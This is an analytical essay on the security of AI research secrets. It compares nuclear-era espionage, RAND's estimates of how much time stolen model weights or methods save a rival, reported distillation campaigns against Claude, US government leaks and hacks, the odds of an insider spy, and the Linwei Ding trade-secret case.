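On 11 August 1945, five days after Hiroshima, the US government released an official account of the Manhattan Project, known as the Smyth Report. It left out the most technical secrets but revealed the effort's scale and described the methods of separating uranium isotopes. Gordin writes that Soviet engineers used it as a guide to those methods, a checklist of problems to solve and a primer for the thousands of people who joined the Soviet project without knowing any nuclear engineering. Readers could also find hints about what did not work by noticing which approaches the report left out.

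Groves supported publication. Some officials thought a democracy should tell its citizens about such a weapon, and some expected the Soviets to learn most of the contents anyway. Groves also wanted clear limits on what former employees could discuss, because he feared that uncontrolled leaks would start a scientific row that reached Congress. His critics thought that even an outline of the American programme would save the Soviets time. Gordin thinks the critics were "more right than wrong", although neither side knew that Soviet spies had already supplied many of the missing details.

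Putting AGI research under government would not guarantee that it stayed secret. Officials answer to voters and legislators, and they may have good reasons to explain what they have built.

### Weights and methods save time differently

A rival that steals model weights can run the model at once and adapt it without further research, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's report on protecting research secrets. The time saved depends on how far behind the rival was. If it would have trained an equally good model nine months later, the theft saves nine months on that model. The benefit then shrinks as newer models come out, unless the stolen one is good enough to speed up the rival's own research. Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of a model that good, but the rival would still need enough chips to run many copies of it.

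Stolen methods can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, though they don't give it a working model. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A lab that had stolen the technique before its inventors published it could have made each later generation of its models more useful, but it would still have needed chips, data and capable engineers. A thief without these could sell the method to someone better equipped, or use it to fix one weakness.

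A method has what RAND calls a shelf life. It loses its value when something better replaces it or when a rival discovers it independently. Some methods give their owner an advantage for years, and others for only a few weeks.

### From a lead in methods to months saved

RAND reports that, for language models tested between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. If a rival is behind by a given number of months in methods alone, its disadvantage is:

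computing power needed, compared with the leader = 2^(months behind ÷ 8)

A lab that is 12 months behind needs about 2.8 times (2^1.5) the leader's computing power to get the same result. A lab that is 24 months behind needs eight times (2^3) as much. A lab that steals the leader's methods no longer needs the extra computing power.

RAND also gives a more recent trend, citing a November 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. Methods have been delivering roughly a threefold gain each year, while the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold. Threefold a year is very close to the older rate and to Aschenbrenner's estimate of half an order of magnitude. These figures may not be independent of one another, however, and the eight-month measurement stops in 2023. The result is sensitive to the rate, especially for longer leads:

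| Time for computing needs to halve | Value of a 12-month lead | Value of a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 times the compute | 64 times |
| 8 months (RAND) | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times |

The rival would have closed some of this gap without stealing anything. Suppose that it is increasing its computing power fivefold a year and improving its methods at the eight-month rate. Together, these gains make it about 14 times more capable of training a strong model each year. At that pace, it would take about five months to match the 2.8-fold gain from stealing a 12-month lead, and about nine months to match the eightfold gain from stealing a 24-month lead. The theft therefore saves less than half the time the leader spent getting ahead.

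Theft saves a rival more time when chips are scarce, because the rival cannot buy enough computing power to get the same result. If export controls limited the rival to doubling its computing power each year, the same two thefts would save it about seven and 14 months. RAND similarly says that stolen methods can help a rival offset a disadvantage in hardware.

These figures are usually too high, because they assume that the rival steals the whole lead, understands it immediately and had discovered none of it already. They could be too low if the stolen method does something that extra computing power could not.

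A rival with good methods still needs chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained models competitive with leading American ones on several tests, using about a tenth of the computing power. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for one model's final training run, which excluded earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A rival without such a stock of chips would have got much less from the same ideas.

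### Copying a model through its public service

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, needs no spy inside the project. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the requests targeted the abilities Anthropic considered most distinctive, such as writing code and using software tools.

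Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but the labs allegedly went through resellers that spread their requests across many accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic blocked an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

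Anthropic says it traced accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders have only Anthropic's account of it, and Anthropic used the disclosure to argue for chip export controls it already supported. None of the three labs had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

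Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar accusation in a memo to the House Select Committee on China, saying that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American labs. DeepSeek had not commented on the memo, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* OpenAI explained its evidence less than Anthropic did, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* points out.

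In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign that extracted 28 million responses, according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Anthropic claimed in a letter that such copying would help China match its advanced Mythos Preview model sooner. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment from the state-run Global Times, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Tian Feng, who once headed a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that distillation was a common technique in the industry and that the accusation was meant to hold back China's progress. Labs do often distil models, including their own, but Anthropic's charge is that the operators took Claude's responses without permission.

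On 8 September the National Security Agency issued an advisory, and US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The accusations gave official support to American developers' complaints, and by then Anthropic's own list of accused Chinese labs had grown to seven.

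None of these disclosures shows how many months the copying saved. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges in Anthropic's February count, yet it was the best known of the three labs. The volume of traffic is a poor measure of what a lab learned, because a few well-chosen questions might be very useful. EconoTimes notes that the published figures do not show how much distillation contributes to China's AI industry as a whole. These numbers alone are therefore not enough to support the House Committee on Homeland Security's finding that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation.

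They also don't show how far behind the Chinese labs would be without theft. Liu reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot all had models in the top 15 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in February. That suggests they were fairly close to the leading American companies, but a ranking does not measure a lag in months. The lag matters because a rival six months behind can save at most about six months by copying today's best model.

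Unlike a rival that steals the weights, one that distills a model has to wait until the leader gives customers access, then collect answers and train a model of its own. Anthropic argues that doing this at scale requires advanced chips, so chip restrictions should slow distillation as well as ordinary training. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but its point about training is sound.

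A closed government project could shut this route almost completely, but it would have to refuse access to everyone outside the project. A ban on Chinese customers alone would not be enough, since Anthropic's did not keep them out. The Chinese labs could also keep copying any models that American companies still sold to the public, though these would presumably be weaker than the project's own.

### Hiring, publication and independent discovery

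Some research knowledge is hard to steal because nobody has written it down. Experienced researchers develop what computer scientists call taste, a sense of which problems are worth working on. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies cannot easily pass this on, so a rival may need to acquire the researchers themselves. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union took about 200 people from Germany to work on uranium enrichment and other parts of its nuclear project. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, became a key figure at the plant that made uranium metal for Soviet reactors and received the country's highest civilian honour after its first nuclear test in 1949.

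Koval and Seborer were less useful to Moscow after they left the United States because of distrust. A Chinese company that hires a researcher openly has less reason to worry about a planted agent, and it can have the researcher work with its own staff.

A government project could make it harder for its researchers to leave for a rival and could threaten them with prison for disclosing secrets, but it could not take back what former employees already knew. Strict vetting might also send some good researchers to China, as the case of Qian Xuesen suggests.

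Publication can help a rival even when the author does not mean it to. Around 1940 the physicist Rudolf Peierls, a refugee from Germany working in Britain, published a paper on how to calculate the critical mass, the amount of material needed for a chain reaction. He later recalled wondering whether he should have published it. By 1941, before the first intelligence from Britain reached Moscow, Khariton and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich had used the paper to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235.

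AI researchers have similarly published some of their most important ideas, including RLHF and the transformer, the design on which today's leading language models are built. A closed project could stop its staff from publishing, but methods already in print would remain public. Universities and foreign companies could also keep publishing unless the government extended its secrecy rules far beyond the project.

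Independent discovery would be the hardest route to close. The Soviet hydrogen bomb allows an unusually direct comparison between stolen and original ideas. In 1948 Fuchs gave Moscow details of an American design, and the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study the weapon. Only Zeldovich's group received the stolen material. The other group included the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who came up with a different design that the Soviets tested successfully in August 1953. American physicists later found that the design Fuchs had passed on would not work.

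In 1955 the Soviets tested a more powerful design based on a principle that American physicists had discovered a few years earlier. Holloway thinks the Soviets found the principle themselves. He cites a letter in which the project's leaders wrote, shortly before the test, that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of it.

A rival can rediscover a method more easily when it can see that the other side has succeeded. RAND notes that outsiders can spot some AI methods, such as those behind reasoning models, from how a product behaves and then work out how to reproduce them. A closed project that released no products would give away fewer clues, so rivals might spend longer on approaches it had already found useless. But it could not hide its success for long if government used the AI conspicuously, and a rival that saw the results would probably put far more money and people into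 its own programme, as Stalin did after Hiroshima.

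## How well has the US government kept its secrets since 1945?

Since 1945, spies, leakers and hackers have repeatedly got past the US government's strongest protections. They have taken secrets from the CIA and from the National Security Agency (NSA), whose expertise Aschenbrenner wants to use to protect AGI. Hackers have also broken into computers at the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The government did keep a few other secrets for years.

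### Spies with clearances

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked against Soviet intelligence, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in April 1985 and offered to sell secrets. The most valuable were the names of Soviet officials who secretly worked for the CIA. Ames gave most of these names to the KGB, and the Soviet Union executed at least ten of the officials. The CIA soon noticed that its agents were disappearing, but the FBI did not arrest Ames until February 1994. In the meantime, he passed two polygraph tests and paid cash for a house he could not have afforded on his salary.

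Ames had worked at the CIA for more than 20 years before he started spying, so a background check when he was hired had little chance of stopping him. Ana Montes was working for Cuba almost from the start of her career. A fellow graduate student, Marta Velazquez, recruited her, and in 1985 the two women travelled to Cuba on false passports for training that included practice polygraphs. A background check could have stopped Montes, but she became the top Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for 17 years.

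Both cases are among those in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Defense Department of 209 Americans known to have committed or attempted espionage or related crimes since 1947. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, the authorities caught 19 before they could pass anything on. Thirty-four of the other 48 spied for at least a year, and 12 of those for at least five.

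Herbig calls it heartening that long spying careers have become rarer. Among people who began between 1947 and 1979, 37 per cent spied for five years or more, compared with 18 per cent of those who began after 1989. Some of that fall probably isn't real, because she groups spies by when they started and her data end in 2015. A spy who began in 2005 and escaped notice for 15 years isn't in them. Velazquez, for example, began in 1983, and the public did not learn of her case until 2013.

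### A warhead design and an unknown thief

In 1995 a Chinese source gave the CIA a Chinese document, dated 1988, that contained some classified details of the W-88, a compact thermonuclear warhead that Los Alamos designed and the United States puts on submarine-launched missiles. The document did not show how China had got the details.

Investigators concentrated on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos. He had copied a large amount of nuclear weapons code onto portable tapes, but prosecutors never charged him with giving China the W-88 design. After nine months in solitary confinement he pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him. The FBI later widened its search because many other offices and contractors had held the same information.

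The size of the loss is also in dispute. In 1999, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. US intelligence agencies agreed that year that spying had given China at least basic design information, but they could not tell how much of its progress came from spying and how much from published material, contact with foreign scientists or its own research. If a rival suddenly adopted one of an AGI project's methods, the project could be just as unsure whether the method had been stolen, and might spend years investigating the wrong person.

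### The files on people who hold clearances

In 2014 hackers used a contractor's login details to enter the network of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. They eventually took the records of about 22 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. Many of the records came from security clearance investigations, which cover applicants' debts, drug use, relatives and foreign contacts. American officials privately and sometimes publicly blamed China.

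OPM kept these files on unclassified systems, although they would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach and what to offer. An AGI project that vetted its staff as intensively as Aschenbrenner proposes would create more such files and have to protect them almost as carefully as its research.

Foreign intelligence services still look for people with clearances. In June 2026, American officials said that websites allegedly linked to China had posed as consulting companies and persuaded US officials to sell sensitive government information (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say*). No public evidence connects these sites to the OPM files. The approach doesn't require the files, since many people advertise their clearances when they look for work.

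### Snowden and the NSA's reforms

Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. How many of them he gave to journalists is disputed. He had been a system administrator, and system administrators have more access than ordinary users ("privileged access") because they maintain an organisation's computers.

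Anne Neuberger, who became the NSA's chief risk officer after the leaks, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to recognise that "trusted insiders could pose real threats". The NSA began to require two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks and decisions about sensitive data. It also monitored staff for unusual behaviour and ran independent audits to find breaches of the rules.

The two-person rule matters most for an AGI project. If copying the weights requires a second person's approval, an insider has to recruit or deceive a colleague, and a colleague he tries to recruit may report him.

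The NSA put its reforms into a programme of 40 measures called Secure-the-Net, which its director wanted finished by June 2015. That month the agency told Congress it had completed 34. In 2016 the Inspector General checked seven that dealt with privileged access, visiting four sites. The results were mixed:

- **Done:** The NSA had created a tiered system of access for administrators. It had also reviewed who held privileged access and removed it from people who did not need it.
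- **Partly done:** It had introduced two-person control of data centres and machine rooms, and a second login check for some administrators. But at three of the four sites the auditors found unlocked server racks.
- **Not done:** It had not fully installed technology to monitor privileged users. Nor had it reduced the number of those users, or the number of staff allowed to move data on portable drives.

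The auditors also found that before the leaks the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. Officials had tracked them by hand in a spreadsheet that they no longer had. After the leaks, they made users reapply for privileged access and treated the new total as a reduction, but the number then kept rising. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) credits the agency with cutting its number of system administrators. Both findings can be true, because system administrators are only some of the privileged users.

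The NSA replied that its progress in a short time was "a good news story" and that no measures could remove the risk entirely. The auditors accepted that the reforms had reduced some of the risk. The audit still counts against a government project, because three years after the worst leak in its history, with Congress watching, the agency with perhaps the best security expertise in the country had not finished basic work on the weakness Snowden exploited.

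A 2026 case shows that insiders still get through, and that the state can catch them. Nathan Laatsch pleaded guilty in August to transmitting national defence information to a foreign government. He was an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, the office that is supposed to find people like him (Cullum, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*). He was reportedly unhappy with the Trump administration. The FBI intercepted the documents by setting up a dead drop, a hiding place where a spy leaves material for someone else to collect (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info*).

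In October the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor with top secret clearance. Prosecutors allege that he searched for classified reports "far outside his own duties" and passed information to his girlfriend, who published a newsletter. Their evidence includes database logs and records of his badge swipes, according to The Straits Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (2026). No court has yet tested the charge. If it is true, the logs helped to identify him, but only after at least five articles based on secret reports had appeared that year.

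### How the CIA lost its hacking tools

The CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence developed hacking tools on its own network. In spring 2016 an employee stole at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes of data from that network, according to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017). The range is wide because the CIA did not monitor users' activity on the network. WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft in 2022, and a judge later sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

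The network was officially accredited and met all the agency's requirements at the time, but users shared administrators' passwords, and the CIA had no effective controls on portable drives. It had not compartmentalized most of the sensitive tools, and users could reach old data indefinitely. The CIA task force also admitted that the agency had been too slow to add safeguards it knew it needed after breaches at other agencies.

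According to the task force, the center had prioritized building cyber weapons over securing its own systems because it was under pressure to meet "growing and critical mission needs". This secret government unit neglected security without facing commercial competition, which Aschenbrenner blames for weak security at the labs. A national project racing China would be under similar pressure to deliver, as Groves was when he cleared scientists he had doubts about.

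The CIA concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the network's "Gold" folder, which held the finished versions of all the tools. The folder was better protected than the rest of the network, and at several terabytes it was harder to copy out. The weights of a large AI model can also run to terabytes, so limiting how fast data can leave a building might help protect them, though it would do much less to protect a research idea that fits on one page.

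The NSA lost hacking tools too. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them. The public still doesn't know how the group got them. In May 2017, attackers used one of the tools to spread WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. The US government later linked the attackers to North Korea, which may have had no part in stealing the tools.

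### Break-ins at the nuclear weapons agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, maintains the American nuclear stockpile. Hackers have reached its networks at least twice in recent years, both times through commercial software.

In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management program sold by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update, including the National Nuclear Security Administration and several other federal agencies. The Department of Energy said the code had reached only its business networks and had not affected its most important national security work.

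In July 2025 attackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's document-sharing program, SharePoint. Microsoft identified three Chinese groups that had been exploiting the flaw since at least 7 July, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, was one of hundreds of organisations affected (Salem, 2025, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*). The attack reached the department on 18 July. A spokesman said it had hit only a small number of systems, according to Cyber Daily, and agency sources said they had no evidence that the attackers had taken classified or sensitive information.

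According to Quartz, the flaw affected only organisations that ran SharePoint on their own servers, and the department said its wide use of Microsoft's cloud service had limited the damage. In this case, the version that a private company ran was safer than the one the government ran itself. This is weak evidence that private companies are safer in general, since state hackers have also broken into Microsoft's cloud.

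These break-ins are the most encouraging of the failures because both times the attackers got into ordinary office systems but, as far as anyone has said publicly, did not reach the weapons designs. Separating classified networks from the rest seems to have worked. An AGI project could do the same, but it would have to put its research, computing clusters and staff's daily work on the protected networks.

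### How the losses came to light

| Loss | Time before discovery | How the government found out |
|---|---|---|
| Ames's spying | Almost nine years to his arrest | A joint CIA and FBI investigation |
| W-88 details | At least seven years | A Chinese source handed over a document |
| OPM files | About 11 months | OPM staff noticed suspicious traffic |
| Snowden's documents | Up to ten months | Snowden went to journalists |
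| CIA hacking tools | About a year | WikiLeaks announced that it had them |
| SolarWinds intrusion | About nine months | A private security company found it on its own network |
| SharePoint intrusion | Less than two weeks | Outside researchers noticed the attacks |

Government investigators or security staff discovered the breach in only two of the seven cases. In two others, the leak became public because the person responsible wanted it to. A state that steals a secret usually has good reason to hide the theft. The CIA task force wrote that if someone had stolen the hacking tools for a foreign state, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It said the same of the vast majority of data on the CIA's specialised systems.

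Nobody can work out from a list of public cases like this one what share of its secrets the government keeps. The list leaves out thefts that nobody has detected, which are probably the ones that helped rivals most. It also leaves out secrets kept so well that outsiders have never heard of them.

### Secrets that held

The best-known American success is the F-117 stealth aircraft, the first operational aircraft designed around avoiding radar detection. Lockheed flew a small demonstrator in 1977 and the F-117 itself in 1981. Pilots trained at night from a remote base in Nevada, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge the aircraft until November 1988, five years after it entered service.

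The secrecy was incomplete. The government had announced in 1980 that it was working on stealth, and by 1986 a toy company was selling a model of the supposed secret fighter. But the model had smooth curves, while the real aircraft was made of flat panels. Outsiders had learned that the plane existed without learning how it worked. Lockheed, a private company, designed and built it under government security rules, so this success is evidence that state protection can work without state ownership.

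Part of the science had never been secret. Lockheed's engineers relied on equations that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in Moscow in 1962. The Soviet Union had not seen the theory's value when it allowed its publication, but the Americans protected what they built with it.

Later stealth work leaked. Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who helped design the B-2 stealth bomber's engine system, later sold stealth technology to China. Herbig notes that Gowadia named several countries he had approached or supplied. In 1999, Yugoslav forces shot down an F-117 and kept the wreckage, which foreign engineers could then examine.

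The British intelligence agency GCHQ kept a mathematical idea secret for longer. In 1970 one of its staff, James Ellis, showed that two people could in principle exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do this in 1973. The idea, now called public-key cryptography, protects most commerce on the internet. GCHQ did not reveal its part in the discovery until 1997.

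By then the secret had been worthless for two decades. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, in California, published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published a method much like Cocks's the next year. GCHQ kept the secret for 27 years, but its lead lasted only about six years on the idea and four on the method. An algorithmic secret in AI is a close parallel, and far more people are looking for new AI methods today than there were academic cryptographers in 1973.

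Both successes had advantages that an AGI project might lack. Only a handful of people at GCHQ worked on the idea. Many more worked on the F-117, but they only had to protect it for a few years. Most importantly, neither secret had outside users. The F-117 was not for sale, and GCHQ made little practical use of its discovery. A project of a few hundred people that worked for two years and released nothing might keep its secrets as well. A model that thousands of officials used every day would be much harder to protect, even if the public had no access to it.

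### The odds of a single insider

One spy may be enough, so the size of a project matters even if almost everyone in it is loyal. Let *p* be the chance that a person with access becomes a spy in a given year, *N* the number of people with access and *t* the number of years. The chance that one person stays loyal for one year is 1 − *p*. For the project to have no spy, that has to happen *N* × *t* times, so the chance of at least one spy is:

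P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

For 2,000 people over five years, *N* × *t* is 10,000 person-years. The chance of at least one spy is then about 10 per cent if the yearly risk per person is 1 in 100,000, and about 63 per cent if it is 1 in 10,000.

Herbig's figures give a rough rate of spying among ordinary clearance holders. Of the 67 known offenders who began between 1990 and 2015, 37 held a clearance when they started. The number of clearance holders varied over that period and was above four million in 2015. A cautious average of three million over the 26 years gives 78 million person-years, or about one known spy per 2.1 million person-years. At that rate, a project of 2,000 people would have a 0.5 per cent chance of a spy in five years.

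Undetected spies would raise the rate, but they would have to far outnumber the known ones to explain the higher figures. A risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean about 780 spies in that period instead of 37. A risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 7,800, which is hard to believe.

But the average clearance holder is a poor guide to the risk that an AGI researcher would spy. Most of the millions of clearance holders know nothing that a foreign service would pay much to learn, and many have probably never met a foreign recruiter. If AGI became China's first priority, its intelligence officers could study every person on the project, look for debts, grievances or relatives in China, and make repeated approaches. RAND's top class of attacker has a budget of $1 billion, which would be $500,000 per person for a project with 2,000 employees.

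Los Alamos suggests how high the rate can go. Even if the laboratory employed 5,000 people for three years, which is a high estimate, its four known spies amount to about 1 in 3,750 employees per year. At that rate, the AGI project would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one spy. This is probably too high for China today, because Communist sympathy made recruitment unusually easy in the 1940s. The true figure could lie almost anywhere between the two estimates, though 0.5 per cent looks far too low given the attention AGI would attract.

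The formula also assumes that people become spies independently of one another, but Velazquez recruited Montes, and friends or relatives recruited about two-fifths of the recruited spies in Herbig's latest group. If spies cluster, a project is somewhat more likely to have none, but a project that has one is more likely to have several. A pair of spies could also defeat a two-person rule. The formula also doesn't account for spies who fail. The authorities intercepted 28 per cent of the latest group before they passed anything, although that share is probably too high, because the data include every intercepted spy but may miss successful ones.

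Reducing the number of people with access is the most direct way to lower the risk:

| Yearly risk per person | 50 people for five years | 2,000 people for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | Over 99.9% |

Situational Awareness puts the number of people who need the full details of a breakthrough in the dozens, which is close to the size of the smaller group in the table. A rival that knew who they were could concentrate on them, so each would face a higher risk than one employee among 2,000. The smaller group would still be safer unless the extra attention made each member about 40 times as likely to spy for the rival.

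## What do recent Chinese espionage cases against US technology firms show?

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI data centres in 2022 and 2023 while starting a business in China. This is the best-documented theft of AI secrets from an American company. A jury convicted him of theft and economic espionage, but the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to help the Chinese government. Chinese intelligence was much more clearly involved in some other cases, but those concerned jet engines and email rather than AI.

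### What Ding took and how he copied it

Ding came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019. He wrote software that helped Google's graphics chips run machine-learning work efficiently, and his job gave him access to confidential documents about the company's data centres.

A jury found that a former Google engineer stole seven categories of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The secrets covered Google's AI chips (called Tensor Processing Units), its graphics-chip systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. None was a trained model. A rival could have used the information to build better computing clusters, but it would still have had to get the chips and train its own models.

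The number of files in prosecutors' allegations rose from more than 500 in March 2024 to more than 1,000 in February 2025. By June 2026 they put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages, which seems to cover only pages containing trade secrets.

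Google had taken reasonable precautions. The original indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), lists guards, cameras, badge-controlled doors and two-factor logins. Google restricted the most sensitive documents to employees who needed them for their work, and it limited network access for staff travelling in China. Its software logged certain transfers of data out of the network and compared badge records with logins to flag employees who seemed to be in two places at once.

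Ding evaded the transfer controls with software that came with his work laptop. He copied text from Google's files into Apple's Notes application, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that the Justice Department alleged this method avoided detection by Google's data loss prevention system. Presumably the PDFs no longer resembled the files the system protected.

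Ding began on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese AI company, offered to make him chief technology officer on about $14,800 a month. Ding spent that winter in China, where he helped Rongshu look for investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software for training large models. He did not tell Google about either company. That November he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that mentioned the company's experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

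### How Google caught him

Google did not detect any of this until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He then signed a statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the hundreds of files he had taken earlier. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and he resigned on 26 December.

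Around 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It locked his laptop, searched his network activity and found the year of uploads. Investigators also saw video of another employee scanning Ding's badge at the entrance to his building. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Ding had asked an intern to do this while he was in China so that he would appear to be in the office.

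The FBI acted fast, carrying out its first search on 6 January, the day before his flight. By then, the first files had been in his personal account for more than 19 months, and he could have opened them from China or sent copies to anyone. The evidence had been in Google's records all along, and the company found it quickly once it had a reason to look.

### What prosecutors proved about the Chinese state

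American law treats economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets as separate crimes. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must also show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Ding argued before the trial that no government had sponsored or coordinated his actions. Judge Vince Chhabria replied that the law did not require this, Courthouse News Service reported. But he also said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

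After an 11-day trial in January 2026, the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of each crime. Prosecutors showed that in late 2023 he applied to a "talent plan", a government programme in Shanghai that rewards people for bringing their expertise to China. In his application, he promised to help give China computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". Prosecutors also produced evidence that he intended to help two state-controlled bodies with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

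The difficulty was that prosecutors had told the jury the theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence of his plans with state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. After the trial, they argued that he could have had the plan from the start. They also pointed out that he had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was certainly interested in working with the state. Chhabria answered that they had never presented that download to the jury as a theft.

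Judge Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions on 20 August, but the theft convictions stood. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were connected with the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. He wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had decided to "make money off the Chinese government". In an earlier order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

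On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervision. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the judge thought that too light for a "systematic, brazen" theft. Ding also had to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage convictions, and Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

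On 19 October, before the appeals were resolved, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and said that the country's AI achievements came from its own research and had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports. The indictment alleged that Ding had signed over 7 per cent of his company in exchange for capital, which would be consistent with the denial if the money never arrived.

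Harris and Harris cite Ding's theft as part of their evidence that China has penetrated the frontier labs. The case shows that one employee could take a large quantity of valuable AI secrets and use them to promote a Chinese company. It is weak evidence about what Chinese intelligence can do, because nobody has yet shown that Chinese intelligence was involved.

### An intelligence officer and a jet engine

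Xu Yanjun was an officer in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security. The Justice Department says that from 2013 he used false names, front organisations and universities to approach experts at aviation companies. He and his colleagues would invite an engineer to give a talk in China, and they would pay the engineer's travel costs and a fee.

One target was an Ohio-based engineer at GE Aviation, which had a big lead in making engine fans from composite materials. He gave a talk at a university in Nanjing in 2017 and met Xu, who was using an alias. The FBI found out about the trip, and the engineer agreed to cooperate. Early in 2018 Xu asked him for design information, and GE and the FBI sent a two-page document as bait. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop and arranged to meet him in Europe.

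Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived in April 2018, and Belgium extradited him. An American jury convicted him in 2021 of attempting and conspiring to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. China's foreign ministry called the accusations a fabrication. The United States released him in a prisoner exchange with China in November 2024.

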